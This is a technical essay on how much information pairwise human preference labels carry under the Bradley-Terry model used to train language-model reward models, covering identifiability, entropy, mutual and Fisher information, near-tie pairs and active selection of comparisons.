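# How much information pairwise comparisons carry about human values under the Bradley-Terry model

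## What does one Bradley-Terry comparison measure?

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one item beats another in a pairwise comparison, whether the items are chess players, wines or chatbot answers. Developers of language models use it to turn human judgements that one answer is better than another into numerical scores, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on this kind of training, gives an example in which an annotator sees two answers about the capital of France. Answer A is just "Paris". The annotator prefers answer B, which adds that Paris became the capital in 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower.

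That judgement is one comparison, and the dataset keeps only a binary label from it, B over A. The label doesn't record whether the annotator liked the date, the tower or just the extra length, or how close the call was. Lambert also shows a comparison with no correct answer, between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish written by different chatbots. Preference training relies on tens of thousands of labels like these.

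### The formula

The model assigns each response a hidden score, its reward r. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Chance that the annotator picks A | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1 to 1 |
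| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 55 to 1 |

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the longer answer about Paris is ahead by a gap of 1. About 27 annotators in 100 would still pick the bare "Paris", so a dataset with one label for this pair has about a 27% chance of recording the preference backwards. When the gap is near 0, the label is almost random.

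*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about the source of randomness that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, but adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The same formula also results if the noise comes from the act of comparing instead of from the annotators.

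The two stories predict the same labels, but r means something different in each. In the first, a 73% preference means that 73% of people prefer one option and 27% prefer the other, and r is something like the centre of a population's opinions. In the second, r is a standard that everyone shares but applies inconsistently. A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish the two, so calling r "human values" in the singular seems to assume a shared standard that the data can't establish.

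### Shifts and noise

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 1,000 to both leaves it unchanged. In a tournament where some chain of matches links every pair of players, this leaves one arbitrary constant for the whole table, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. Language-model training leaves one arbitrary constant for each prompt, because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, and points out that equivalent rewards produce identical preference probabilities. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that induce the same preferences, as *Invariance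 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states.

Suppose two kind and careful answers to one prompt have rewards 3 and 2, and two harmful answers to another prompt have rewards −7 and −8. Both pairs produce the same label statistics because the rewards differ by 1 in each. A comparison therefore measures only how good an answer is relative to the alternative shown.

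The unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect the choice among answers to that prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal language model under the usual training objective. The constant does matter if someone reads the reward as an absolute grade, for instance to decide whether the best available answer is good enough to send. Sun and colleagues study an alternative, comparing answers to different prompts, which would determine the differences between the constants. With enough of these comparisons, only one unknown constant would remain, shared by all prompts.

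The second thing a comparison doesn't measure is the noise scale. Sun and colleagues write the formula in a more general form, σ((μ_A − μ_B)/b), where μ is the typical value an annotator perceives in a response and b is the spread of the noise around it. A gap of 2 with b = 2 gives the same 73% chance that A is preferred as a gap of 1 with b = 1. The labels determine only the ratio of the gap to b, so the usual convention is to set b to 1 and measure reward in units of noise.

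A large gap between two fitted rewards means that people reliably choose one option over the other, but we can't tell from the labels how much the difference matters to them. A hurried panel and a careful panel may hold the same values, yet the hurried one will produce smaller gaps. Likewise, a difference that people care about deeply but judge erratically can yield the same labels as a trivial difference that they judge steadily.

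### Origins and use in training

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare two things by comparing their impressions of them, which vary with Gaussian noise. Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects these derivations and many more, and notes that Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model usually fit data about equally well.

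*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the model its present role. The researchers paid contractors to watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and to choose the clip that showed better behaviour. A neural network predicted a reward for every moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards replaced r in the formula. The researchers adjusted the network until its predicted probabilities fitted the contractors' choices, while a second network learned to maximise the predicted reward. They also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. This assumption limits the predicted probability of any choice to at most 95%.

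Training on text follows the same outline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reward model made from a version of GPT-3 with its last layer removed, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. For each comparison the training procedure then tries to reduce the loss

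−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.13 if the network scored the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if the chosen response was 2 points below. In the second case, training strongly raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it in *Reward Modeling*, is a language model with one small linear layer on top that turns its final internal state into a score. Adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the InstructGPT team shifted the scores afterwards to make answers written by their annotators average zero. They then trained the language model to produce responses with high reward. Direct Preference Optimization, by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and fits the same Bradley-Terry formula using the language model's own probabilities.

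Reward modelling differs greatly from chess because a given response is typically compared with only one other response, once. Nobody could estimate its reward from that single label. By contrast, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from competing chatbots. That is over 26,000 comparisons per model, which is plenty to estimate 130 scores.

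The approach works because the same function computes every response's reward from its text. A label on the Paris pair therefore changes the predicted reward of other answers, including answers that no annotator has seen. So a comparison gives information about the whole reward function, although the label depends on that function only through the two values r_A and r_B.

### Entropy, information and precision

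Four quantities from information theory and statistics come up when measuring how much information a label carries, and they are easy to confuse.

Entropy is the unpredictability of an outcome. For a coin that lands heads with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which gives 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 for a coin with two heads. Entropy also supplies one of the arguments for the Bradley-Terry formula. Among all the win probabilities that reproduce each competitor's observed number of wins, as Hamilton and colleagues show, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, so in that sense they add the fewest assumptions.

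A label can have high entropy and still carry no information about the reward. For example, if an annotator ignores both answers and flips a fair coin, the label has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for a binary label.

Mutual information is the quantity that catches this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another. For a reward R and a label Y,

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

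where H(Y | R) is the entropy that the label still has, on average, for someone who already knows the reward. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, and somebody draws one blindly and tosses it. The toss has 1 bit of entropy. For a person who knows which coin it is, 0.81 bits remain, so the toss carries 0.19 bits about the identity of the coin. For the coin-flipping annotator both terms equal 1 and the mutual information is 0.

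The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to record each outcome when someone expects Q but the truth is P. Mistaking a 75% coin for a fair one adds 0.19 bits per toss. Mistaking a fair coin for a 75% coin adds 0.21 bits, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the average divergence of a person's beliefs after an observation from their beliefs before it. In the drawer example, one toss moves the odds between the two coins from 50–50 to either 75–25 or 25–75. The divergence is 0.19 bits either way, so the mutual information is also 0.19 bits.

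Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an outcome responds to a small change in a parameter θ. It is the expected square of the derivative of log P(Y; θ) with respect to θ, and it isn't measured in bits. No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below the inverse of the Fisher information. If the parameter is a coin's probability of heads, p, each toss contributes 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a fair coin. After 100 tosses the total is 400, so the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/√400, or 0.05. The amount of information depends on the choice of parameter. For the coin's log-odds, the scale Bradley-Terry uses for rewards, each toss contributes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin.

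### What counts as known beforehand

The number of bits a label carries about the reward depends on what one already knows. Somebody who already knows which coin came out of the drawer learns nothing about the coin from the toss, even though they still can't predict the result. In the Bayesian version of the model that Fang and colleagues describe, one starts with a prior distribution over rewards and multiplies it by a factor σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for every label. The same label therefore carries different amounts of information under different priors. A reader who knows nothing about people might learn something from the Paris label, but a reader who already knows that people tend to like a relevant extra fact learns less. Fisher information needs no prior, but one has to choose a parameter value at which to evaluate it.

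The count also takes the pairs as given, so it excludes what the prompts and responses reveal about people, such as what they ask and how they write. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual analysis assumes that the choice of what to compare is independent of the hidden scores. The count is still valid when pairs are chosen using earlier labels, because it already includes those labels. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs this way, sending out the clips on which several copies of their reward predictor disagreed most.

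Some datasets break the assumption. Lambert describes pairs that developers build automatically. For example, they sample one response to a request to describe the ocean in all lowercase, sample another with the lowercase instruction left out, and label the first as better. The label by itself carries zero bits, because anyone who knows the procedure can fill it in without asking an annotator. Anything a reward model learns from the pair about following instructions comes from the person who designed the procedure.

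## How many bits about the reward can one comparison carry?

One comparison carries at most 1 bit about the reward. If the reward gap is 1 or smaller, it carries less than a fifth of a bit.

Both figures follow from the definition of mutual information, I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R), where Y is the label and R is the whole reward function. Mutual information is symmetric, so the label reduces uncertainty about the reward by exactly as much as knowing the reward would reduce uncertainty about the label. The second reduction is easy to compute because both terms on the right are entropies of a two-way outcome. Computing the uncertainty about R directly seems infeasible in a neural reward model, where R can depend on billions of weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár et al., 2011) used this symmetry to choose which questions to ask.

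### The derivation

Let g be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and let h(p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Somebody who knows the reward function knows g. For them the label is a coin with probability σ(g), and its entropy is h(σ(g)). Averaging over all the gaps that seemed possible beforehand gives H(Y | R) = E[h(σ(g))]. Somebody who doesn't know the reward function expects the first response to win with probability E[σ(g)], so H(Y) = h(E[σ(g)]). Subtracting one from the other,

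I = h(E[σ(g)]) − E[h(σ(g))].

Now suppose that a coin flip decides which response comes first, and that the reader has no idea which of the two is better. A gap of +x is then exactly as likely as a gap of −x. Since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, the first response wins with probability ½, the label has 1 bit of entropy, and

I = 1 − E[h(σ(g))].

The coin flip doesn't guarantee this if the reader can guess the better response from the texts. If the two rewards differ by 1, a reader with no idea which response is better gets 0.16 bits from the label, but a reader who is already 90% sure gets only 0.06. The shorter formula gives an upper limit for readers who can already guess the direction.

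*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) applies the same subtraction to robots that learn by asking people to compare movements. It describes the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's. If the question is whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, the robot can't predict the answer, but the person is also unsure, so the two terms nearly cancel. With the ideal question, half of the possible reward functions make the first option almost certain to win and the other half make the second almost certain to win, so the answer carries almost the full bit.

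For a neural reward model, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) estimates both terms from several versions of the network. If half of the versions score the longer Paris answer 1 point higher than the other answer and half score it 1 point lower, their average prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of entropy. Each version by itself gives a 73% probability to the answer it scores higher, and that prediction has 0.84 bits of entropy. The estimate is the difference, 0.16 bits. If every version predicted 50%, the estimate would be 0.

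### Why a label about one pair can't say more about everything else

A label on the Paris pair carries no more information about the whole reward function than about this one pair, even though it also changes the predicted reward of other answers. Someone who knows g can predict the label just as well as someone who knows every reward, so H(Y | R) = H(Y | g), and therefore I(R; Y) = I(g; Y).

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer adds a relevant date, and that annotators either always prefer the date or always prefer its absence, with no noise. Before any labels, each of the 1,000 outcomes has 1 bit of entropy. One label settles all of them, but it carries only 1 bit, because every outcome depends on the same unknown. Adding up the separate reductions gives 1,000 bits only by counting that bit 1,000 times. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) analyses this kind of transfer and finds that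 one label can improve forecasts of other labels only to the extent that the labels are correlated. The learner's beliefs must include those correlations before the label arrives.

A comparison label can be very useful without carrying many bits. How useful it is depends on what the learner already believes about how the rewards of different answers are related, and the bit count doesn't include that.

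### Bits by size of gap

The easiest case to calculate is one where the reader knows the size of the gap but not its direction. All the uncertainty is about which response is better, and I = 1 − h(σ(gap)). For a gap of 1, the better response wins 73.1% of the time, so the remaining entropy is

0.731 × log₂(1/0.731) + 0.269 × log₂(1/0.269) = 0.330 + 0.510 = 0.840 bits,

which leaves 0.160 bits of information.

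| Size of gap | Better response wins | Entropy left (bits) | Information (bits) | 0.18 × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.840 | 0.160 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.130 | 0.870 | 2.9 |

A label from an annotator who picks the better answer 73% of the time carries less than a sixth as much information as a noiseless label. At 88% accuracy, it carries less than half as much.

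The last column is an approximation for small gaps, and it takes two steps to derive. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(g) ≈ ½ + g/4. And for a coin that is only slightly unfair, h(½ + d) ≈ 1 − 2d²/ln 2. Putting d = g/4 into the second formula gives

I ≈ g² / (8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18 × g² bits.

The approximation has no term proportional to g because entropy peaks for a fair coin and is flat at that peak, so a small bias barely changes how unpredictable the coin is. Halving a small gap divides the information by four, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 1/90 as much information as a gap of 1. The approximation is accurate to within 4% at a gap of 0.5 and about 13% too high at 1. It is useless by a gap of 4, where it exceeds the 1-bit maximum.

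Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general version, in which the gap can take any of a finite list of values. The information is about one eighth of the variance of the gap in nats (natural-log units), or about 0.18 times the variance in bits. It depends on the variance rather than the average squared gap because someone who already knows the gap exactly has nothing to learn about it from a comparison.

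Xing's formula also accounts for inattention and habits. If an annotator notices only half of the difference between two answers, the effective gap halves and the information falls to a quarter. If an annotator would choose the first response 73% of the time when the two are equally good, the information from small gaps falls by about a fifth, even if whoever reads the labels knows about the habit and corrects for it.

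### When the size of the gap is unknown too

In practice, nobody knows the size of the gap beforehand. People commonly assume that gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, so most pairs are fairly close and a few are far apart. The information one comparison carries is then the average of 1 − h(σ(g)) over this distribution.

For s = 1, a sum over whole-number gaps is already accurate. Each weight below is the height of the normal curve at that gap, combining the positive and negative sides.

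| Gap | Information (bits) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3989 | 0 |
| ±1 | 0.1601 | 0.4839 | 0.0775 |
| ±2 | 0.4729 | 0.1080 | 0.0511 |
| ±3 | 0.7246 | 0.0089 | 0.0064 |
| ±4 | 0.8700 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | 1.0000 | 0.1352 |

Using steps of 0.5 instead of 1 also gives 0.1352. The same method, with finer steps where the distribution is wide, gives the other values.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Information per label (bits) |
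|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.580 |
| 10 | 0.815 |

Houlsby and colleagues give a good approximation that needs no numerical integration and can be used to check these numbers. It assumes Gaussian noise in the judgements instead of logistic noise. For a gap centred on zero, the information in bits is about 1 − C/√(s² + C²), where C ≈ 1.04 and s is the gap's standard deviation in units of the Gaussian noise. Dividing the original standard deviation by 1.7, the customary factor for matching the two noise curves, gives s. The result is 0.13 bits for an original standard deviation of 1 and 0.34 bits for 2.

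The figure of 0.135 bits is lower than the 0.160 bits for a gap of exactly 1, although the average squared gap is the same. The information from a single pair levels off as the gap grows, so the few pairs with large gaps don't make up for the many with gaps near zero.

The information per comparison also approaches 1 bit slowly. For large s the shortfall is roughly 1.9/s, because the share of pairs within a few units of a tie shrinks only in proportion to 1/s.

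The answer therefore depends heavily on s, which is an assumption. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives each item's reward an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1. The difference between two rewards then has a standard deviation of √2, and a label carries about 0.22 bits. This prior is an illustration, so the 0.22 bits isn't a measurement of people. More careful annotators would also raise s, because reward is measured in units of the annotators' noise.

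### Learning the order and learning the size

All of these bits are about which response is better. A single label says nothing at all about how much better, provided that the reader had no idea of the direction beforehand. If the gap has size m, the first response wins with probability

½σ(m) + ½σ(−m) = ½,

whatever m is. Seeing that the first response won is therefore equally likely for a tiny gap and a huge one. (If the reader already knew the direction, the label would say something about the size, since an upset suggests a small gap.)

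A second label on the same pair can provide information about the size of the reward gap. Suppose the gap is either 0.5 or 4, with equal probability, and two annotators judge the pair independently. They agree 53% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 96% of the time if it's 4. If they agree, the probability of the larger gap rises from 50% to 65%, and if they disagree, it falls to 7%. The two labels together carry 0.21 bits about the size of the gap, although either one alone carries none.

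With many labels on the same pair, the frequency of each choice gives a quite precise estimate of the reward gap. When the gap is 1, the standard error after 100 labels is about 0.23.

Repeated labels reveal the size of the reward gap only because they are noisy. If annotators never made mistakes, the better response would win every time, whether it was ahead by 0.01 or by 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite data, noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones do, because noiseless comparisons reveal only an order. A hundred noiseless labels on one pair carry 1 bit in total, all of it in the first label, while a hundred noisy labels on a pair whose gap has a standard deviation of 1 carry a little over 2 bits.

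*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows why knowing the order of outcomes may not be enough to choose between actions. In its example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives either a win or a reward of −10, with equal probability. Noiseless comparisons establish that winning is better than the safe outcome, which is better than losing. But the risky action is the better choice only if the win is worth more than 10, which can't be determined from the order.

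Noisy labels would settle the question in principle, but it could take a great many of them. If the win is worth 9, an annotator prefers the safe outcome to it about once in 8,100 comparisons, and if it's worth 11, about once in 60,000. Telling 9 from 11 by frequency takes tens of thousands of labels on that single pair, unless there are outcomes between the two whose smaller gaps one could measure and add up.

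The sizes of the reward gaps also depend on the assumed shape of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose one pair splits 73 to 27 and another 98 to 2. The second gap is 4 times the first under Bradley-Terry, but only about 3.4 times under Thurstone's Gaussian model. The order of the two responses in each pair is the same under both models.

### Preference datasets rarely repeat a pair

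Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real preference datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, so they don't show how often one option in a pair is preferred to the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the size of a particular reward gap, but I think such datasets may still contain some information about size.

A reward model pools similar pairs. If answers with a relevant date beat answers without one 73% of the time across 1,000 different pairs, the model can estimate a typical gap of about 1. But pooling combines gaps of different sizes. The overall frequency would still be 73% if half of the pairs were exact ties and the other half had gaps of about 3.2.

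Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the best language model. The proof assumes that each label records exactly which response is better, so it excludes learning from noise in the labels. Their other objection is that even an accurately measured gap doesn't show how much a difference matters. For example, a response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that fixes dangerous medical advice might each win nearly 100% of comparisons with the uncorrected version.

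One remedy is to record something besides the choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Xing measured how much this could add, using an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and the average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times would presumably be less informative when people compare answers, because they would include reading time.

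Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people directly how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took them roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. Some of that advantage was inevitable, because only the first model had been trained on payment amounts.

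## Do near-tie pairs carry the least information or the most?

A label on a near-tie carries almost no information about which response is better, but it carries more Fisher information about the reward gap than a label on a pair with a clear winner. The second fact is the basis for the standard advice in Stanford's slides that comparisons with uncertain outcomes contribute the most information and easy ones contribute little.

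The Fisher information takes one line to calculate. Let p = σ(g) be the chance that the first response wins. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to g is 1 − p if the first response wins and −p if it loses, so the expected square is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼.

| Size of gap | Better response wins | Bits about the direction | Fisher information about the gap | Standard error after 100 labels |
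|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.160 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.473 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.870 | 0.018 | 0.75 |

(The last standard error is rough, because 100 labels would include only about two upsets.)

The Fisher information falls because the label's probability barely changes once the gap is large. Increasing the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the better response's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but increasing it from 4 to 4.5 only raises the chance from 98.2% to 98.9%. So if 100 labels on a pair split evenly, we can be fairly confident that the gap is between −0.4 and 0.4, although we don't know which response is better. If the true gap is 4, 100 labels will show clearly which response is better, but our estimate of the gap could be off by more than 1 in either direction.

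### Known ties and possible ties

Mutual information also depends on what the reader knew before the label arrived. When the reader is only slightly unsure about the gap, it has a simple relationship to Fisher information:

mutual information ≈ 0.72 × Fisher information × variance of the gap, in bits.

This rewrites Xing's small-gap formula, and at a tie it gives the 0.18 × variance from the previous section. Fisher information measures how much the reader learns per unit of uncertainty, and the variance measures how much uncertainty there is. If the reader already knows that a pair is close, the variance is tiny, so they learn almost nothing from the label even though the Fisher information is at its maximum.

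| Reader's belief about the gap before the label | Label entropy (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 4 | 1 | 0.580 |
| Centred on 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The top three rows have the same label entropy because the reader would give either response a 50% chance of being preferred, but the information varies by a factor of about 300. The reader is unsure in the top row because the responses are almost equally good, and in the third mostly because they don't know which response is much better.

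Two rows have a standard deviation of 1, one centred on a tie and the other on a clear win. The label carries about seven times as much information in the row centred on a tie. The textbook advice is therefore right when the reader is equally unsure about the size of every gap, but misleading when the reader knows that some pairs are close.

The plausible reward functions disagree most about the pair with the highest mutual information, so Houlsby and colleagues named the rule of choosing that pair Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

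### How many labels it takes to find the better response

Suppose we know that the gap is either δ or −δ, and we want to use n labels to find out which it is, with at most an α chance of error in either case. Xing proves a lower bound on n.

If the gap is δ, the first response wins with probability p = σ(δ), and if the gap is −δ, it wins with probability 1 − p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two possibilities, in nats, is

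D = p ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1)δ = δ tanh(δ/2).

Divergences of independent labels add up, so n labels have a divergence of nD. By Pinsker's inequality, no event can differ in probability between the two cases by more than √(nD/2). But a test with error α has to answer "δ" with probability at least 1 − α in one case and at most α in the other, which is a difference of 1 − 2α. Therefore 1 − 2α ≤ √(nD/2), or

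n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (δ tanh(δ/2)).

For δ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, this gives at least 325 labels. The number actually needed is higher because Pinsker's inequality is loose. The best test here is a majority vote, and the normal approximation to the vote count gives n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)², or about 1,080 labels.

| Size of gap | Lower bound on labels (5% error) | Labels needed by a majority vote |
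|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 14 | about 45 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

At a gap of 2, a majority of three labels is right 96% of the time. Settling one pair with a gap of 0.1 takes as many labels as settling 360 pairs with a gap of 2.

Working out which response in a near-tie pair is better is rarely worth the effort. If we pick the wrong response from a pair with a reward gap of 0.1, we lose only 0.1 of reward. This assumes that the gap in the labels reflects the real difference in quality, which it doesn't if annotators overlook something important.

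### Trade-offs and near-duplicates

People train reward models to score new responses, which doesn't require knowing which response is better in every pair. A pair can help improve those scores even if its own two responses are exactly tied.

The simplest version gives each response a list of features and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this to language models by treating the inputs to the reward model's final linear layer as the features. If x is the difference between the features of the two responses and w is the list of weights, the gap is w·x, and one label carries the Fisher information matrix

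p(1 − p) · x·xᵀ

about the weights. The factor p(1 − p) favours ties, as before. The other factor, x·xᵀ, grows with the square of the difference between the responses.

Suppose there are two features, factual detail and brevity, and the true weight of each is 1. Consider two pairs:

- In one pair, the first response has 3 more units of detail and 3 fewer units of brevity, so x = (3, −3).
- In the other, the responses are nearly the same text, and x = (0.1, −0.1).

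Both pairs have a gap of exactly 0, so each label is a fair coin flip. But the matrix entries are ±2.25 for the trade-off and ±0.0025 for the near-duplicates, which is 900 times smaller. After 100 labels, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is 0.07 for the trade-off and 2 for the near-duplicates. Reaching 0.07 with the near-duplicates would take 90,000 labels.

This is because the trade-off would not be a tie if the weights were different. If detail had a weight of 1.5 and brevity 0.5, the detailed response would be ahead by 3 and win 95% of the time. The near-duplicates would differ by only 0.1, so an even split would still be likely. For a reader whose belief about the difference between the weights is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, one label on the trade-off carries about half a bit, and one on the near-duplicates carries 0.002 bits.

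However, no number of labels on exact ties can establish the overall size of the weights, because doubling both weights leaves every exact tie a tie. That requires pairs in which one response is better. For x = (1, 1), the gap is 2, and the label is informative about the sum of the two weights but not about their difference.

A gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, is best for measuring the overall size of the weights. The Fisher information about the logarithm of that size is g² × p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.44 for this gap, compared with 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.02 for a gap of 8. With only one feature, this is all the information a pair carries about the weights, and exact ties carry none because the two responses must be identical in that feature.

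### Choosing pairs in practice

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs, including random choice, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. They used responses and text representations from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, labelled them with an existing reward model instead of human annotators, and retrained their own reward model. They repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured how well the new model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

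Two versions of a rule called D-optimality gave the best results for the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs than those of the other rules. D-optimality chooses the batch whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, which roughly minimises the volume of the region where the true weights could lie. A batch of 100 copies of the same trade-off has a determinant of zero because it leaves some combination of weights undetermined, so the chosen pairs must also differ from each other.

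Choosing the pairs with the highest predicted label entropy or the largest predicted gap did worse. Entropy depends only on the factor p(1 − p), so it can't distinguish a trade-off from a near-duplicate. When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, the entropy rule improved more than any other, probably because two equally good answers to different prompts are rarely near-duplicates.

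A version of BALD for batches also did worse than D-optimality, which is surprising because the two rules are nearly the same when the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian version did worse because it also requires assumptions about the network's earlier layers. So choosing pairs by the right quantity may not help if that quantity is poorly estimated.

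The entropy rule does much better at ranking a fixed set of items. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item and repeated every setting 50 times. They drew the items' scores with a standard deviation of 15 and varied the noise in each judgement from almost 0 to 10. The entropy rule, which compares the pair with the most uncertain outcome, gave the most accurate rankings at noise levels up to 5. At 10, a rule designed to increase the spread of the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty did better.

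These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues because separate items share no features. Each item has its own score, so x is always +1 for one item and −1 for the other, and there are no near-duplicates in the earlier sense. A pair's information therefore depends only on p(1 − p) and the uncertainty about the two scores.

The difference at high noise was small. With 10 items and 100 comparisons, the median ranking had about four of the 45 pairs in the wrong order under the entropy rule and about three under the other rule. Jayasinghe and colleagues think the entropy rule selected pairs for uncertainty that came from the noise and that more comparisons could barely reduce. Even their highest noise level is fairly mild. In Bradley-Terry units, using the factor of 1.7 from the previous section, the gap between two random items has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5, so most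 labels are quite reliable.

In one of the same simulations, with 15 items, the entropy rule never compared about half of the possible pairs, yet its rankings were as good as those of versions that had to explore more. If A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, there's little reason to compare A with C. In another test, with 10 items and a noise level of 5, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin flips had almost no effect on the median ranking error.

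Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report a larger saving. In their simulations of 100 items, a tournament that pairs items by p(1 − p), based on the results so far, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The two methods also calculate scores differently, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference. The paper calls p(1 − p) an approximation to mutual information, but it approximates label entropy. Label entropy is a reasonable substitute for mutual information here, since there are no near-duplicates and every item starts out equally unknown, but it would be a poor one for a pool of similar answers.

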